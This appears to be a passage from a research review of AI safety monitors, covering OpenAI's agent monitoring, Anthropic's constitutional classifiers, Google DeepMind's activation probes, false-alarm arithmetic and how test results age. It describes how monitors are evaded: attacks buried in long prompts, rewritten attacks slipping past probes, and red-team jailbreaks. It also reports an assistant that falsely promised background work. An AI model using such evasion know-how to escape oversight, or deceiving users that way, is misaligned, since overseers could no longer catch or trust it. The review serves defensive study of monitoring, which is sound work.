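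Trying 100 random rewrites of each outlier instead of one can greatly increase the miss rate. If the monitor accepts 1% of random rewrites, and the rewrites are independent, it will accept at least one of 100 for 63% of the outliers. A guided search that produced a miss for 70% of them would look alarming compared with the 1% miss rate for single rewrites, but the guidance would have added only seven percentage points over 100 random rewrites. Someone would still have to confirm that the accepted rewrites were outliers.

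## What is known from monitors in use

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) describes how the company monitors the AI agents that work inside it. The system has four automated layers, followed by a human response. The first layer consists of activation probes, which are small classifiers that read the monitored model's internal activations. The next three are a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation.

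OpenAI tests this system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits current internal traffic, and runs red-teaming exercises, in which testers try to defeat it. Recorded incidents are realistic because they are real events. Simulated attacks and red-teaming address what an adversary might do. Red-teaming is the closest of these to a generative worst-case search, since the testers look for inputs that the monitor accepts and can write anything. None of these tests requires the input to stay within a small distance of a known outlier. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) also treats fixed tests, monitoring and adversarial auditing as separate measurements, each with its own limits.

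In March 2026, OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents used GPT-5.4 Thinking to read an agent's actions and reasoning after each session, and passed suspicious cases to people, as Tarre (2026) reported in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*. According to IT Brief UK, the monitor covered tens of millions of coding sessions in five months. About 1,000 conversations set off moderate alerts, many because of OpenAI's own red-teaming, and no real conversation reached the highest severity level. If the total was 20 million sessions, there was about one moderate alert for every 20,000.

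### Trained classifiers, not OOD monitors

None of the production monitors described here is known to be an OOD monitor in the strict sense. Anthropic trains its constitutional classifiers on conversations that a language model generates from written rules about harmful and harmless content. Google DeepMind trains its probes on prompts labelled as cyberattacks or harmless. Both are guard models, so they should accept a harmless conversation no matter how strange it looks. OpenAI's reviewers look for misbehaviour rather than unfamiliarity.

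One OpenAI project shares the purpose of an OOD monitor, which is to catch failures that nobody listed in advance. In *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, Sheahan (2026) had language models search ChatGPT conversations for signs that the user's mood had worsened, then judge whether the assistant had done something to cause it. Conversations in which the user's mood worsened were about twice as likely to contain violations of OpenAI's rules for model behaviour.

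In one case, the assistant kept promising to work in the background and deliver a result later, which it could not do. The user waited for hours before it admitted this. The failure resembles the one in MOOD's playlist conversation. In this case, the user's frustration exposed the failure, but only after the harm was done. A user who never noticed the deception might not have become frustrated.

### False alarms and running costs at Anthropic

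*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that Anthropic's first published system caused about 19 more refusals in 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, an increase of 0.38 percentage points, and added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor that uses much less compute. A probe reads Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations while the model writes, and sends suspicious exchanges to a larger classifier. The final score combines the probe's and the classifier's scores.

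Anthropic ran the successor on live traffic for a month from 1 December 2025 in a shadow deployment, which scored the traffic without blocking any of it. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic. The whole system flagged 0.05% of queries and used 3.5% as much compute as the earlier design. Some flags were presumably correct, so the false positive rate was at most about 0.05%, a twentieth of the 1% that Feng and colleagues allow in their main experiments.

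A false positive rate measured on one collection of harmless conversations may not hold on another. Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds of two earlier systems so that each would refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. On production traffic, one refused 0.073%, almost twice the other's 0.038%.

Red-teamers found one high-risk vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts on the new system, compared with 13 in 695,000 attempts on an earlier design. Cunningham and colleagues define a high-risk vulnerability as an attack that obtains detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. The new rate is about a quarter of the old one, but it is based on a single vulnerability. If both systems were equally vulnerable and the attempts were independent, there would still be about a 15% chance that at most one of the 14 vulnerabilities would be found in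 the new system.

The outcome also depends on who searches. For an intermediate version, participants in Anthropic's bounty programme found no attack that worked on all eight questions at the required level of detail, but experts outside the programme found such attacks using automated tools and a lot of effort. A tester who had only the first result could have wrongly concluded that none existed.

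### Long prompts and other shifts at Google DeepMind

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested probes meant to detect cyberattack requests from the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash. The main difficulty was prompt length. They trained most of the probes on short prompts because training on long ones cost 22 times as much, but real users may paste in whole codebases. They therefore built test prompts that placed either attack requests or ordinary coding requests among large amounts of code. The prompts with ordinary requests averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

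| Monitor | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 13.69% | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 9.98% | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.40% | 1.34% | 1.17% |
| Attention-trained probe, highest-scoring tokens | 8.35% | 0.0% | 43.97% |
| Selected probe, highest-scoring short window | 8.58% | 3.03% | 1.23% |
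| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a prompted classifier | 8.58% | 6.06% | 0.7% |

The linear probe fails on long prompts because averaging dilutes a short attack, as it does with perplexity. Taking the highest token score avoids this dilution but makes false alarms more likely as prompts get longer. If tokens are independent and an ordinary token has a one-in-a-million chance of scoring above the threshold, a 500-token prompt causes a false alarm about 0.05% of the time, and a 900,000-token prompt about 59% of the time. The selected probe averages over windows of ten tokens and takes the highest window, which mostly avoids both problems.

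The linear probe missed nearly every attack in long prompts, and no search was needed to make it fail. To find this weakness, a tester had to think of varying prompt length. A norm-bounded test around short prompts could not have revealed it, and neither could a generative search whose variation model contained only short conversations.

The selected probe also missed 26.25% of attacks that developed over several turns, although its training data included such conversations. It flagged 11.48% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security, but this figure is imprecise because the published percentages are consistent with a test set of only 61 conversations.

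The selected probe missed 42.46% of short attacks that a language model had rewritten, compared with 8.58% of short attacks in their original form. An automated judge checked that the rewritten prompts still led to harmful answers. Kramár and colleagues had first tried using feedback to improve each attack over several rounds, but this was not significantly better than rewriting once. Most of the increase in missed attacks apparently came from the rewriting, and the search added little, although a stronger search might have added more.

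These results informed the probes that Google deployed, but they were not measured on those probes. The long prompts were also synthetic, so the table does not show how often an attack appears inside a million tokens of code.

Probes are attractive mainly because they are cheap to run. Kramár and colleagues estimate that they cost less than one ten-thousandth as much as a language model classifier. They also combined a probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash, using Flash only for the uncertain cases. The combination had a lower measured error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, though the error bars were wide.

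### How many alarms are real

Kramár and colleagues weighted false alarms on everyday prompts ten times as heavily as missed attacks when choosing their thresholds, because real attacks are very rare. That rarity supports giving false alarms much more weight.

If a service handled 10 million conversations a day and 100 of them were real failures, a monitor with a 1% false positive rate would raise about 100,000 false alarms. With a recall of 45.7%, the published average for MOOD's best combined monitor, it would catch about 46 of the failures, so about one flag in 2,200 would be real. If each flag took a minute to check, checking them all would take about 208 people working eight-hour days.

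The share of flags that are real is called precision. If π is the share of conversations that are failures, r the recall and α the false positive rate, then

precision = rπ / ( rπ + α(1 − π) ).

At the same recall, reducing α to 0.05% would leave about 5,000 false alarms, and one flag in 110 would be real. But recall would probably fall, as it did for the MOOD monitor at stricter thresholds.

A second check helps more. If a slower monitor reviewed the original 100,000 flags, dismissed 99% of the false ones and kept 90% of the real ones, people would receive about 1,000 false alarms and 41 real failures. This is a good reason to use several layers, as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all do in some form. A test of the first layer alone therefore gives little information about how many alarms reach a person.

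Precision usually looks far better on test sets than on real traffic, because test sets contain a much higher proportion of failures. For example, Sheahan's test set for the language model judges deliberately includes extra problematic conversations. If half the conversations in a test set were failures, a monitor with 45.7% recall and a 1% false positive rate would have a precision of 98%.

A worst-case score cannot be used to estimate the number of false alarms or π. The search looks for the lowest score among outliers, while the number of false alarms depends on how many inliers score above the threshold. A monitor that flagged every input would pass every worst-case test and produce almost 10 million false alarms a day.

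Yoon and colleagues' MinRank comes closer because it counts inliers. CSI would need a 31% false positive rate to catch the house number it detects worst. At 10 million inputs a day, that would mean about 3.1 million false alarms, so an operator would almost certainly accept missing it.

### How test results age

Developers change their monitors often, and each change can invalidate earlier results. A probe reads the activations of one particular model, so a new model needs a new probe. New reference data can invalidate results just as much, as with the 20 Swahili conversations in MOOD.

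Retraining a monitor on the misses from a search also makes those misses a poor guide to what it still misses. Suppose a search finds 100 misses, the developer adds them to the training data, and the new monitor flags all 100. Recall on those inputs has risen from 0% to 100%, but the monitor may still miss thousands of similar ones. The old misses can show whether a known failure has returned, but the tester has to run the search again to find the new monitor's worst case.

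Results measured on user traffic can become outdated as the traffic changes. OpenAI cautions in the GPT-5.4 Thinking system card that its tests on recent conversations "reflect a particular point in time", because both the traffic and OpenAI's processing of it drift. Anthropic's 0.05% figure likewise covers one month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic. It could rise or fall if users asked for different things or pasted in more or less text, even if the classifier stayed the same.

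### Failures that nobody found

Reports from production are the best evidence on running costs and on how often alarms occur, but much weaker evidence on how often failures occur, because people see only the cases the monitor flags. If OpenAI's monitor reviewed 20 million sessions without a single alert at the highest severity, such alerts probably occur less than once in 6.7 million sessions. The corresponding limit on real failures depends on the monitor's recall. It is about one in 3.3 million sessions if recall is 50%, and about one in 67,000 if recall is 1%. Recall is unknown for kinds of failure that no developer has foreseen.

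IT Brief UK also says that the monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported. This is useful evidence because the employees did not rely on the monitor's verdict. But people tend to notice obvious misbehaviour, which is probably also the easiest kind for a monitor to catch, so full recall on the reported cases doesn't imply high recall on subtle ones.

Random audits of accepted conversations avoid this bias but need very large samples when failures are rare. In the example with 10 million conversations a day, the monitor misses 54 failures and accepts about 9.9 million conversations. A reviewer would have to read about 183,000 randomly chosen accepted conversations, on average, to find one miss. A language model could read that many, but its recall and false positive rate would limit the audit.

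Outsiders cannot repeat most of these measurements, because they lack access to the traffic and usually to the monitor. Some developers have started to give independent testers access. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes a three-week exercise that found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's system as it stood on 21 July. OpenAI staff received a 61-page report on the exercise. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) proposes that evaluators working inside a developer check, among other things, whether monitors cover every internal use of its models and would detect an agent operating without permission. The AI safety organisation Apollo Research has announced a first pilot of this approach with OpenAI.
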